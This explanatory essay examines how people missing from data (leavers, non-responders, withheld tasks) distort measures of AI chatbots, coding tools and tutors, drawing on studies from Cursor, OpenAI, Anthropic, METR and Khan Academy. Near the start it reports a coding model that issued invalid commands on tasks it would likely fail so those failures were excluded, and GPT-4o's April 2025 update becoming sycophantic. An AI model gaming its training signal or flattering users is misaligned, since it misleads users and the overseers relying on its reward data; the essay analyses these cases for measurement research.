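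Users who have given up may still respond politely. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, retrained small language models every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. One version of the system that interpreted their reactions counted polite resignation as success, and three of its five runs collapsed. A stricter version, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five runs close to the best achievable result for two weeks. Those runs then declined slowly because clear verdicts were scarce. In a customer-service setting where customers couldn't see whether the task had been done, 80% of the examples the model learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

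Training can also change which events the company counts. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding-tool company Cursor updates its model from users' responses as often as every five hours. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then dropped from the data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures, much as a whole-group average counts people who have left.

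The Cursor team argues that real users are hard to fool, so each attempt to exploit the reward works like a bug report. That is true of users who complain, but users who give up on the tool don't send follow-up messages. Cursor reports a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages as one of its improvements. The fall may well reflect better work, but the company would need to check it against the number of people who stopped using the tool.

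### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the chatbot had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

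Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong.

Favourable feedback can miss what matters most, because a thumbs-up records whether someone liked a response at the time, not whether it was honest or good for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

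This case doesn't show that the metrics were wrong because dissatisfied people had left, and the available evidence suggests otherwise. According to four employees cited in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), users in the test preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. If the daily return rate included everyone assigned to the version, departures would have lowered it. The article doesn't give the denominator, but this result would be unlikely if many people had quit during the test.

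Selective rating may have contributed. If people who enjoy praise clicked thumbs-up more often than people who find it irritating clicked thumbs-down, the training reward would have overstated how much users as a whole liked flattery. OpenAI hasn't said how raters differed from other users. But ratings from every user could have caused the same failure if most people like flattery at first. The company could distinguish between these explanations by asking a random sample of users to rate responses, then asking the same people again several weeks later.

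The users who complained weren't a representative sample either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that they were OpenAI's most vocal users. These users were right that the model was sycophantic, as OpenAI agreed, but their complaints don't measure how many people disliked it.

### Whether A/B testing selects for retention

The episode also prompted an argument on AI forums that A/B testing will gradually make chatbots better at keeping people than at helping them. If a company releases only updates that make people more likely to return, the product will accumulate traits that have that effect, as a species accumulates traits that help it reproduce. Some of those traits will be useful, such as more accurate answers. Others might include flattery, unnecessary follow-up questions or a reluctance to admit ignorance.

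A return rate can be calculated over all assigned users, so it can avoid the bias of metrics that count only those who remain. Selecting versions on minutes per remaining user, for example, could even favour ones that drive people away. A return rate can still reward the wrong changes, though, because retention is a poor guide to welfare.

Suppose an update changes a chatbot's helpfulness by h and its appeal for other reasons, such as flattery, by g. The company releases the update if retention rises, which happens whenever h + g is above zero. If h and g are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, released updates improve helpfulness on average, but a quarter of them reduce it. If the standard deviation of g is instead three times that of h, 40% of released updates reduce helpfulness, although the average released update still improves it slightly.

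Helpfulness gets worse on average only if the changes that make a chatbot more appealing in other ways also tend to make it less helpful, and by enough to outweigh the selection for helpfulness. In the second case, the correlation between h and g would have to be below −1/3. An A/B test of retention can't establish whether it is, because the test measures only the combined effect.

Each test also applies only weak pressure, because a decision to release or reject an update carries at most one bit of information, while training can use millions of ratings. But training can add to this pressure. Han and colleagues chose the Love reaction as a training signal partly because people who gave more Love reactions on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, and they suggest training on retention itself. A company that did this would apply the pressure throughout training,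 not just at release.

The history of GPT-4o gives the argument some support. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the April version did best of a handful of candidates in A/B tests, and OpenAI released it over the objections of the team responsible for the chatbot's tone. OpenAI then went back to the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that a newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5%.

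But OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, despite its test results, and the safer model it released in August was less validating. These decisions show that A/B tests alone don't determine what a company releases. In Meta's experiment, training a chatbot on a signal associated with retention made it ask about half as many follow-up questions and say goodbye more often. The side effects evidently depend on which signal a company uses, and training on a signal that correlates with retention won't necessarily increase retention.

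A company could test the argument by comparing the updates it released with those it rejected. It would score both groups on measures it hadn't used to choose between them, such as accuracy and willingness to disagree with a user. If the released updates scored worse, selection for retention would be a likely cause. If they scored better, retention would have been a reasonable guide to those qualities, at least for the kinds of update the company had tried.

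## Published AI findings in which missing people change the answer

People missing from the data can make an AI product look better or worse than it is, depending on why they are missing. Studies of chatbots, programming tools and educational software contain errors in both directions.

### Whether people get better at using Claude

Anthropic (2026) compared new and long-standing users of its chatbot, Claude, using a week of conversations from February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when it also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country.

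Anthropic suggests that people may learn from practice. But it says that early adopters may differ from later ones and that it didn't observe people who had stopped using Claude. The news site The Decoder reported, without these caveats, that getting good results from AI is a skill that improves with practice.

Departures alone could make the average higher among long-standing users, as with posts per user on Reddit. That would happen if people whose conversations fail are more likely to stop using Claude.

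Suppose that everyone uses Claude for the same task and equally often, and that nobody gets better at it. Half of all newcomers succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, so newcomers average 70%. After six months, 70% of the first half and 30% of the second half remain, and those who remain average 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74%. Departures alone have produced a 4-point gap, as large as Anthropic's estimate.

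Controlling for the task can't remove this gap, because everyone in the example has the same task. Some people explain what they want more clearly or know the subject better, and such traits can affect both whether a conversation succeeds and whether the person stays.

People can also drop a task without leaving. Someone who finds Claude good at programming but poor at tax questions may keep using it only for programming. The long-standing users who still ask about tax are then mostly those it helped, so even a comparison within one task leaves out the people who gave up on that task. Anthropic's figures fit this account. Its January 2026 report found that success falls as tasks get longer, and long-standing users tend to bring more demanding work, which should lower their success rate. But controlling for the task reduced their advantage from 5 points to 3, which suggests that on balance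 they bring tasks Claude does well.

Anthropic could learn more by following the same users from the start. The gap between long-standing users and newcomers is the sum of three differences:

1. how long-standing users do now, minus how the same people did in their first weeks
2. how those people did in their first weeks, minus how everyone who signed up with them did
3. how everyone who signed up then did in their first weeks, minus how today's newcomers do

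Any learning appears in the first difference. The second is survivorship, which Anthropic could calculate if it still had the early conversations of people who later left. The third shows whether early adopters differed from the start. Improvements in Claude raise the first difference and lower the third by the same amount, so Anthropic would have to measure those improvements separately, for example by giving people's early requests to the current model. Anthropic says it will be able to separate these explanations more cleanly over time.

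Claude also judged whether each conversation succeeded. If long-standing users state their aims more precisely, Claude may recognise success more easily in their conversations even when its answers are no better.

### Two studies that followed the same people

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 users of WildChat, a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share their conversations.

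| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New and long-standing users in the same week | Success, judged by Claude | Everyone who had already left |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | The same users early and late | Completion, judged by GPT-4o-mini | People active on fewer than four days |
| Zhu and colleagues | The same users from one session to the next | Wording of requests | People with three sessions or fewer |

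Hicke and Tomlinson excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so most of the people they followed were probably new. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. Task completion rose by only 0–2%. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals over time, and people who became heavy users already behaved differently in their earliest conversations. A company that compared its remaining long-term users with newcomers could easily mistake these differences for learning.

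Copilot's user base changed about three times as much as individual users did, mainly because people who joined later had different habits. They wrote more complex messages than those who joined earlier, whereas people who joined Claude recently have been more casual. Comparing old users with new ones would therefore tend to understate learning on Copilot and overstate it on Claude, even if nobody left either product.

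The small rise in completion is uncertain because the measure is poor. On a test sample of WildChat conversations, two people agreed about completion only 62% of the time. GPT-4o-mini often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had set no concrete task, for example when they had only said hello. Random errors of this kind make a real improvement look smaller. The comparison could also miss fast learning, since the first quarter covers ten days for someone active on 40 days.

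Missing people are a less likely reason for the small rise. If people leave because they aren't getting better, measuring only those who stay should overestimate how much people learn in general.

Zhu and colleagues studied how people word their requests, separately from what they ask for. Users with at least ten sessions over at least 15 days settled on two to four ways of wording a request within about five sessions, although they kept bringing new kinds of task. The average at each session covers only people who got that far, so a change in who remained could have produced the trend. But the trend almost disappeared when Zhu and colleagues shuffled each person's sessions into a random order, which kept the same people at every point, so the trend came from people settling into habits.

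This doesn't show that they failed to improve, because someone who finds a wording that works has little reason to change it. WildChat's users were also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

The study does offer direct evidence that people who stay differ from people who leave almost from the beginning. People who varied their wording more in their first few sessions kept using WildChat for longer. Zhu and colleagues measured the distance between requests on a scale where identical wording scores 0. Each extra 0.01 in the average distance between a person's first four requests was associated with about 5.6% more days of use.

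Both studies used older models than Anthropic's, so neither rules out learning among Claude's users. But they make it plausible that much of the 4-point gap comes from which users stay.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment from February to June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%) to finish tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

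In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the benefit has grown. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* that some posts nevertheless presented the update as showing an 18% productivity boost.

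The main problem with METR's study is selection rather than chance. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, eight of them would take 9.5 hours each and the other two would take 2 hours each. If the developer submits only the first eight to the experiment, it shows a saving of 5%. Across all ten, total time falls from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%.

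Developers held these tasks back before METR assigned anything, so the comparison is still fair for the tasks they submitted, but it provides little evidence about the tasks they withheld.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had disallowed AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Unfinished tasks have no completion time, so their outcomes are truncated, which distorts the comparison between tasks with and without AI.

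Truncation can reverse the result. Suppose each arm contains eight short tasks that take five hours each by hand and two long ones that take 20 hours each, and AI shortens every task by a fifth. Developers finish every task with AI but abandon the long ones without it. Finished tasks then average 6.4 hours with AI and five hours without it, so AI appears to make the work 28% slower. Adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take would reduce this error, except where a task was harder than expected.

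If AI never prevents anyone from finishing, METR could calculate Lee bounds for the tasks that developers would finish with or without it. METR would need the share of tasks finished in each arm, which the update doesn't include. The bounds wouldn't cover tasks that developers finish only with AI, which may be where it helps most.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers. The refusals and withheld tasks are convincing reasons to think so, but other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their time hard to record, and some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

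METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50 for everyone at once, so it can't tell how many developers stayed away because of the money and how many because of the ban on AI. Offering different rates at random, as the Norwegian survey did with its payments, would help. If better-paid developers submitted more tasks and saved more time on them, the lower rate must have been keeping out some of the work that benefits most from AI.

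METR's ideas for reducing this bias include running shorter experiments with higher pay and giving developers fixed tasks so that they can't withhold any. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all their tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join.

A later METR survey may be biased in the opposite direction from the experiment. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, and the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer the survey, whereas they were more likely to decline to take part in the experiment.

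Even if everyone had responded, the survey would have been unreliable, because people misjudge the effect of AI on their own work. In METR's first experiment, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey.

Company records can be used to measure productivity without recruiting volunteers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a METR staff note, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Nobody can opt out of this measure, but the inference depends on a line of code being worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

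### The students who use software as recommended

*The 5 Percent Problem*, an Education Next article by Laurence Holt, examines how studies of online mathematics programs choose which students to count. A study by Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons and exercises, covered 99 school districts. Students who used the program for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week gained 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely test scores vary), but only 4.7% of students used it that much.

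Studies of three competing products, DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, reported gains of 0.14 to 0.22 SD for students who followed the recommendations. According to Horn (2024), in *The solution for the ‘other 95 percent’ to learn math*, roughly 5% of students in each study did so.

If 4.7% of students gained 0.26 SD and the rest gained nothing, the average gain across all students would be about 0.01 SD. The true average could be higher if lighter users also learned something, or lower if the heaviest users would have improved without the software. Holt cites a study of another program, Zearn, in Washington, DC, in which the heaviest users were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas. Other studies, including Khan Academy's, found no such pattern.

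Heavy use can also reflect good teaching. According to Holt, the DreamBox study found that usage depended more on teachers and schools than on students' own preferences. Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* gives a similar reason why a simple correlation between usage and test scores is misleading.

One reply to Holt is that light users benefit too. Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) describes a study of about 200,000 students who averaged around six hours a year on Khan Academy. Gains rose roughly in line with practice, and students did not need a minimum amount to benefit.

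The study compared changes in average practice time within the same teachers' classrooms and schools, so its estimate depended less on differences between keen and reluctant students. It projected a gain of 0.085 SD for classrooms that reached the recommended 30 minutes a week, about a third of the 0.26 SD reported for individual students who reached it. The two studies differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of the larger figure reflects who those students were. The newer study wasn't randomised either, so something else may have changed in the classrooms that practised more.

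Khan Academy researchers Yamkovenko, Weatherholtz and Grimaldi also compared students with themselves in *New study finds every minute spent on Khan Academy can lead to measurable learning gains*. They report that students who practised for five more hours than in the previous year gained about one extra point on a standard mathematics test, and say that motivation can't easily explain this. That is true of motivation that stays the same from year to year, but a student who becomes keener on mathematics may both practise more and learn more in class.

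Another reply is that schools can raise the low usage Holt describes. In an experiment in India, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, tested giving students protected, supervised time to practise on Khan Academy. Use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. Few schools may be able to provide that much support, however.

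A trial in Arlington shows how a result can depend on whom researchers count. According to the Overdeck Family Foundation, coaching teachers to use Khan Academy had no effect on mathematics scores across all students in the trial. It raised scores by about 0.12 SD in the third to sixth grades, and gains were more likely among students who practised at least 50 minutes a week. The comparison within grades is fair because coaching doesn't change a student's grade level, although researchers who examine several subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance. But coaching does affect how long students practise, and those who reach 50 minutes might have done well anyway.

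### AI tutors and the students assigned to them

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions instead of giving answers. Students who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions, and the researchers randomly chose which grades in each school would use the software during them. Assignment to the software raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations a year, and by about 0.08 in the second year.

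In this trial, students often left the remedial sessions because they had caught up, and by the final term 40% of the sample had left. Oreopoulos and Low kept those students in the analysis. They still had scores because all students in the district took the same tests.

If the researchers had counted only students still in the sessions, they would have dropped the treated students the software had helped most, making it look worse than it was. The data show some sign of this. Across the full sample, treated students began each term 0.044 SD behind the control group on average, a gap that chance could explain. Among students still in the sessions, they were 0.088 SD behind, which chance is unlikely to explain. But the estimated effect hardly changed, so the bias in this trial was probably small.

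Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, prefers a larger figure from the same trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he calls 0.14 SD the more important result and describes it as the gain among students who stayed in the remedial programme for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low instead describe it as the implied effect of a full year of active participation. Researchers usually estimate such an effect by dividing the effect on everyone assigned by the share of the year in which assignment led students to take part. Here, 0.08 divided by about 0.57 gives 0.14.

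This calculation keeps every student in the comparison, but it assumes that being assigned to the program has no effect on students while they aren't taking part. Comparing only the students who stayed would bring back the bias the researchers were trying to avoid. Both figures are useful, but a school district that adopts the program should expect something closer to 0.08, because some of its students will also leave the sessions during the year.

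Neither figure measures the effect of the AI tutor alone. In 14 of the 18 schools, students in the control group used other mathematics software at least some of the time, and the gains were similar to those found in earlier research on Khan Academy without AI. Although 96% of students with access sent Khanmigo at least one message, the median student used it on only a third of the days they practised. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. An average over only the students who had real discussions with the tutor would have the same weakness as the studies Holt criticised.

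Other trials have found low use. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of an AI tutoring program in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the expected two 30-minute sessions. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results on a later test when the AI tutor was part of a routine in which students had to master each exercise, but these gains were only marginally significant.

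Researchers could measure what the tutor adds by giving Khan Academy to every class, switching Khanmigo on for a random half of them, and testing all the students, including those who never opened it.

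## Measuring whether people are better off, including those who left

Even if a company corrects perfectly for selection and finds that a new version of its chatbot reduces use by 3.9 minutes a day per assigned user, it doesn't know whether anyone is worse off, because people who get their answers faster also spend fewer minutes. The lifetime value that Simionato and colleagues estimated accounts for departures, but it also doesn't show whether users are better off, because it measures what they are worth to the company.

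People can spend less time on a product yet value it about the same, as an experiment at Facebook illustrates. Since 2013, the company has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of ads in their news feed. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) found that people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't, but the two groups valued it nearly equally. The median user with ads wanted $31.04 to give up Facebook for a month, and the median user without ads wanted $31.95, a difference that chance could explain.

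### Use as evidence of benefit

Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, an approach called *revealed preference*. Someone who returns to a chatbot could have used a rival or a search engine, or asked a colleague. They know their own needs better than the company does, and they spend time or money on their choice, which a survey answer doesn't require.

Heavy users can value a product more than light users do even if a change that increases everyone's use adds no value. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) found in *What is Generative AI Worth?* that regular users of AI chatbots valued a month's access at $36.90 more than infrequent users did. The Facebook researchers likewise found that people who spent more time on the site valued it more, but the ads changed how much time people spent there without clearly changing what Facebook was worth to them.

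The main objection to using retention as a measure of benefit is that people may keep using a product for other reasons. Let b be what a person gains by staying instead of switching to their next-best alternative, and let p be the pull of habit or weak self-control, both in dollars a month. The person stays if b + p is above zero. If p is zero, everyone who stays benefits. If p is $10, a person who would be $6 a month better off elsewhere (b = −$6) still stays. A company can raise retention by increasing either b or p, and it can't tell from retention alone which one changed.

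There is little direct evidence on how large p is for AI. In an experiment described below, people who went two weeks without AI reported using it less than a comparison group did two weeks after the break ended, which could mean that some of their earlier use was habit. But usage records from the participants who shared them showed no significant difference.

Lock-in is a separate problem, because a person can be locked in without making any mistake. If moving years of saved conversations would take a weekend, a user may sensibly stay even when a rival product is better. Staying then shows only that the rival isn't better by enough to justify the weekend.

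People can be better off after leaving a product. Suppose a company adds an optional tool that copies saved conversations to a rival's chatbot, and some customers who had wanted to leave now do. Retention falls, but those customers are better off. If the company instead imposes a strict message limit, people who relied on the chatbot leave and are worse off. The two changes could produce identical retention figures.

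### Following up people who leave

The most direct way to tell these cases apart is to measure an outcome outside the product, such as test scores or loneliness, for everyone in both arms. This was possible in the Tennessee tutoring trial because the school district tested all its students, including those who had left the sessions. AI companies rarely have such records, so they would have to survey people.

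For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who replied, 108 had stopped using the service. The other 743 didn't reply, so the share of the original group who had stopped could be anywhere from 9% to 72%.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them later, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. If use caused the lower well-being, retention would be a poor sign of benefit on this service. But people chose whether to use it, and people who are already unhappy may turn to an AI companion more often. The researchers adjusted for well-being at the start, which helps, but they measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, so they couldn't tell which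 came first.

Suppose 5,000 users leave and the company emails all of them a survey. A thousand reply, and 60% of these say they now use something that suits them better. The share among all 5,000 could be anywhere from 12% to 92%, depending on the 4,000 who didn't reply. The company can reduce this uncertainty by following up a random sample of the non-respondents.

The company then picks 400 of the 4,000 at random, offers each of them $50 and keeps calling. If all 400 answer and 30% say they have found something better, the estimate for all leavers is

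(1,000 × 60% + 4,000 × 30%) / 5,000 = 36%

with a margin of error of about four percentage points. This costs $20,000, whereas paying all 4,000 would cost $200,000. If 80 of the 400 still refuse and 30% of the rest say yes, the possible range is 31% to 47%, before allowing for chance. That is still far narrower than the original range.

The method depends more on persistent follow-up than on the payment. In the Norwegian survey, a higher payment brought in more people but made the sample less representative. A company that pays a random subsample and accepts a 50% response rate may do little to reduce selection bias.

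A survey of leavers also can't show what would have happened if they had stayed, so leavers asked whether they are better off have to guess. It is safer to ask people in both arms of a randomized trial the same concrete question, such as how long last week's paperwork took, and compare the answers. Nobody then has to imagine how things would have gone otherwise, because random assignment provides that comparison.

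### Long-run holdout groups

A *holdout group* is a random set of users from whom a company withholds a change for months or years after giving it to everyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities concluded about such experiments at a workshop. Typical tests last three days to three months, although the platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year.

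The experts thought it rare for a long test to reverse the result of a short one. In 95% of 200 tests reviewed at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on Facebook at first, but a year later they were spending more time there than the control group.

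Even without a reversal, a short test can miss much of an effect on retention. On social media, a change to the ranking of posts takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. Sigerson and colleagues say tests of changes to a chatbot's model or instructions may have a similar problem.

A holdout can show whether people are better off only if it includes a measure of welfare, and most companies use holdouts to track engagement and revenue. The Facebook study is unusual in including one. Its holdout was also well designed, because Facebook assigned each account to an arm when the person joined. But the researchers surveyed only people who had been active in the past month, so they missed anyone the ads had already driven away.

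The researchers considered this problem and judged it minor, partly because current users in the group with ads had been on Facebook slightly longer on average. This is weak evidence, because the same would be true if ads had mostly driven away newcomers. In a better check, they added enough long-standing users to the group without ads to equalise the groups' median time on Facebook, and assumed that these added users all had the highest or all had the lowest valuations. The difference between the groups still wasn't significant. Comparing the share of each group's original accounts that were still active would have been a more direct test. Five of the study's seven authors worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, during the research.

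### What people would accept to give AI up

Both studies by Brynjolfsson, Collis and their colleagues measure *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. In the AI study, they asked 1,908 US users in March 2026 whether they would go without all AI chatbots for a month in return for a payment chosen at random between $1 and $500. The share who refuse at each payment level forms a demand curve. The median value is the payment that half refuse, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500.

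The mean was $124.50 and the median about $11. With an estimated 115 million adult users, the annual total is

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion

which is up from $116 billion in July 2025. The gap between mean and median arises because a minority value AI very highly. About 12% refused even $500, so the true mean is probably higher. At the other end, Collis has presented figures in which about 44% of users would have given AI up for a month for $1.

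In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen reports that the total had risen to $183 billion by July 2026. The number of users grew between March and July, while the average value per user fell slightly. The average may have fallen because newcomers get less from AI than existing users do, even if nobody came to value it less. Newcomers lowered the average length of Reddit comments in the same way. The earlier rise in value per user could also have come partly from a change in who was using AI, because each survey questioned different people.

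The annual total is less vulnerable to this problem, since a person who stops using AI is no longer counted as a user and so adds nothing to it. But no one's contribution can be negative. The lowest offer was $1, and the statistical model assumes that every user would need some payment to stop, so a person who would be glad to be rid of AI, or whom it harms without their noticing, is counted as a small gain.

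The offers were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when real money is involved. In the Facebook study, respondents knew that some of them would receive a real offer. Of the 381 people the researchers later emailed, 170 accepted and 113 stayed off Facebook for the month. Some emails probably went to old addresses or spam folders, but some people may also have realized they had asked for too little.

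A company could use this method to compare two versions of a chatbot if it made the offers to everyone assigned to either version, including people who had left. Most leavers would presumably accept a dollar to go without a product they no longer use. Averaging over everyone assigned would avoid the error in the earlier example, where value per remaining user rose although nobody gained. The result would still depend on people knowing what is good for them, because someone with a strong habit may demand a large payment to break it.

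### Two weeks without AI assistants

Researchers can measure how people fare without a product by randomly choosing who gives it up, which avoids relying on people's own valuations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States between May and July 2026. They asked 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

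Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 (p = 0.016). The two-week group also reported more social support and saw more people in person. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the likely explanation is that AI had been replacing ordinary requests for help. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas while without it.

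The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, broader psychological well-being or hours worked. Time spent socialising wasn't significantly higher over the whole period, although the gap between the groups grew from day to day. The two-week group felt more competent and more in control of their lives at the later follow-up, but not at the end of the two weeks. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the group described an improvement, about 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed experience.

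Unequal dropout makes the result on loneliness less certain. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71, and 85.9% of the first group completed the final survey compared with 74.3% of the second. Zhao and colleagues assumed that answers were missing at random, and weighting people by their chance of dropping out gave similar estimates. Lee's method does not need that assumption. It would trim 13.5% of the two-week group's final answers, which would move their average by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction if the answers follow a bell curve. Using scores from before the experiment would narrow that range, but with an effect as small as 0.10, it would probably still include zero. The 0.16 comes from a smaller group, the 442 people who answered the later survey.

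Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. The experiment is good evidence that AI can replace some contact with other people, but weaker evidence of how much lonelier AI makes its users.

The study provides little evidence about people who had already stopped using ChatGPT. The researchers screened 7,900 users and accepted only those who used it for at least 15 minutes a day, had done so for at least a month and would stop using it for $40 a week. The people who value AI most were probably more likely to refuse that sum. Anyone who had quit because ChatGPT left them isolated, or because it was no use to them, couldn't take part. To learn about these people, researchers could pay a random half of a group of former users to return. That would measure the effect of going back, which may differ from the effect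 of never having left.

The experiment also compares using AI with not using it, but people who leave one chatbot often move to another, and their loneliness might not change.

The finding also doesn't prove that users would be better off without AI. Participants required payment to give it up, and most users in the valuation study also put some value on it. They may not have noticed the effect on their social lives, or they may have thought the convenience was worth it. Neither a loneliness score nor a dollar figure is enough to tell which explanation is right.

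### People who never used the product

Every design so far compares people who use a product with people who could use it. A product can also affect people who don't use it, which changes how to interpret the payment someone would need to give it up. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 US college students. Students were asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks, first if they did so alone and then if all the other participating students at their university did too.

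| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit if the other participants are also quitting | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone, including themselves, to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The average user therefore valued having an account but would have preferred that nobody had one. Let u(1) be a person's well-being if they use TikTok while others do, and u(0) their well-being if they alone don't, both measured in dollars relative to a world where nobody has it. The payment needed to quit alone is u(1) − u(0), and the value of TikTok's existence is u(1). The table gives u(1) = −24 and u(1) − u(0) = 55, so u(0) = −79. The average user is $24 worse off than if nobody had TikTok, but would be $79 worse off if they were the only one without it.

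On these figures, TikTok's existence makes a student worse off, but quitting while others stay would make them another $55 worse off. A company would be wrong to treat the student's continued use as evidence of benefit, and a critic would be wrong to assume that the student would gain by leaving.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found in *Product market traps in social media* that students who used TikTok would pay an average of $24 for everyone to quit it. Including students who didn't use it raised the average to $43, so non-users must have been willing to pay more, on average, than users. An average over assigned users would omit these non-users even if it included everyone who had left.

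The evidence has limits. Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to join the experiment, and people who dislike social media may have been keener to take part. The mass deactivation also required two thirds of a university's students to sign up, which participants in the Instagram study thought about 45% likely. But students who thought the deactivation more likely to happen valued Instagram's existence even less. In the same experiment with map apps, users didn't want the apps to disappear, so the negative result for social media isn't simply a product of the method.

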